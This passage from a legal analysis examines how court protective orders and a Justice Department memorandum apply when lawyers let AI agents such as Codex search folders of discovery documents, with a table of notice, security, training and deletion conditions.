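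A party also has reasons to keep some records. The same article covers a memorandum of 3 December 2026 in which the Justice Department tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records show what people instructed an AI system to do and what the system did, and whether the company can justify zero data retention. The memorandum creates no new legal duties and is not about civil discovery, but a party accused of breaking an AI clause has a similar need for evidence. A reliable log of file names and times on Tillman's own computer would have been enough to show which of Airbnb's files Codex opened, without leaving the text of the documents with OpenAI.

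### The same agent under the *Jeffries* order

Tillman's defence would be even weaker if a lawyer for the *Jeffries* plaintiffs kept the companies' documents in a folder on a laptop and let Codex search it through a ChatGPT Business account. Under the March memorandum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a party "intending to use a particular AI Tool" must give notice. Law360 describes this duty as covering use "in connection with discovery materials". Asking Codex to search the folder is such a use, even if nobody uploads a file.

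Removing the stamped documents from the folder would not be enough, because the amended order also covers unstamped ones. In *Airbnb*, by contrast, Codex may still read anything that Airbnb did not mark confidential.

The conditions would apply to the plaintiffs' lawyer as follows:

| Condition | How it applies to the agent | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a chance to object | The lawyer must give notice before using the agent on the folder | Whether an add-on that sends text to another company's model needs a separate notice |
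| Secure environment | The laptop and the account both need protection | Whether the agent may also search the web or run other programs |
| No training of shared models | A Business account meets this by default, but a personal account with training on does not | Whether add-ons follow the same terms |
| Deletion at the end of the case | The lawyer must clear saved sessions and the provider's copies | Whether the original folder must go too |

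The two rulings together create the doubt about the folder. If access counts as submission, everything in the folder is arguably in the AI tool, and the lawyer would have to delete even an unstamped inspection report from the laptop. That would be odd, since the plaintiffs may otherwise be free to keep the report. Moving it somewhere the agent can't access should be enough, as it was for the files on Tillman's drive.

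The wording is also unclear about AI that nobody meant to use, such as an assistant built into the laptop that indexes the folder in the background. Mitchell's summary places all the duties, including those on training and deletion, on a party "intending to use" an AI tool, so a lawyer who did not know about the assistant has probably not broken any of them. But the summary condenses a much longer clause, which may be stricter. The safe course is to switch off such features on every machine that holds discovery materials.

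A lawyer accused of violating the order could point out that Mitchell described the companies' aim as preventing parties from "uploading" documents to open tools. That argument would probably fail, because the word appears in her account of the motion, not in her summary of the conditions. Her concerns about training and clawback also apply equally to text that an agent sends.

Agents also add to the doubt about whether the order covers the companies' own files. If Harcros's engineers use an agent on the maintenance folder that contains the original of the 1995 inspection report, a literal reading of the order might require Harcros to notify the plaintiffs about software its engineers use every day. Harcros would have little basis to object, because the companies wrote the amendment.
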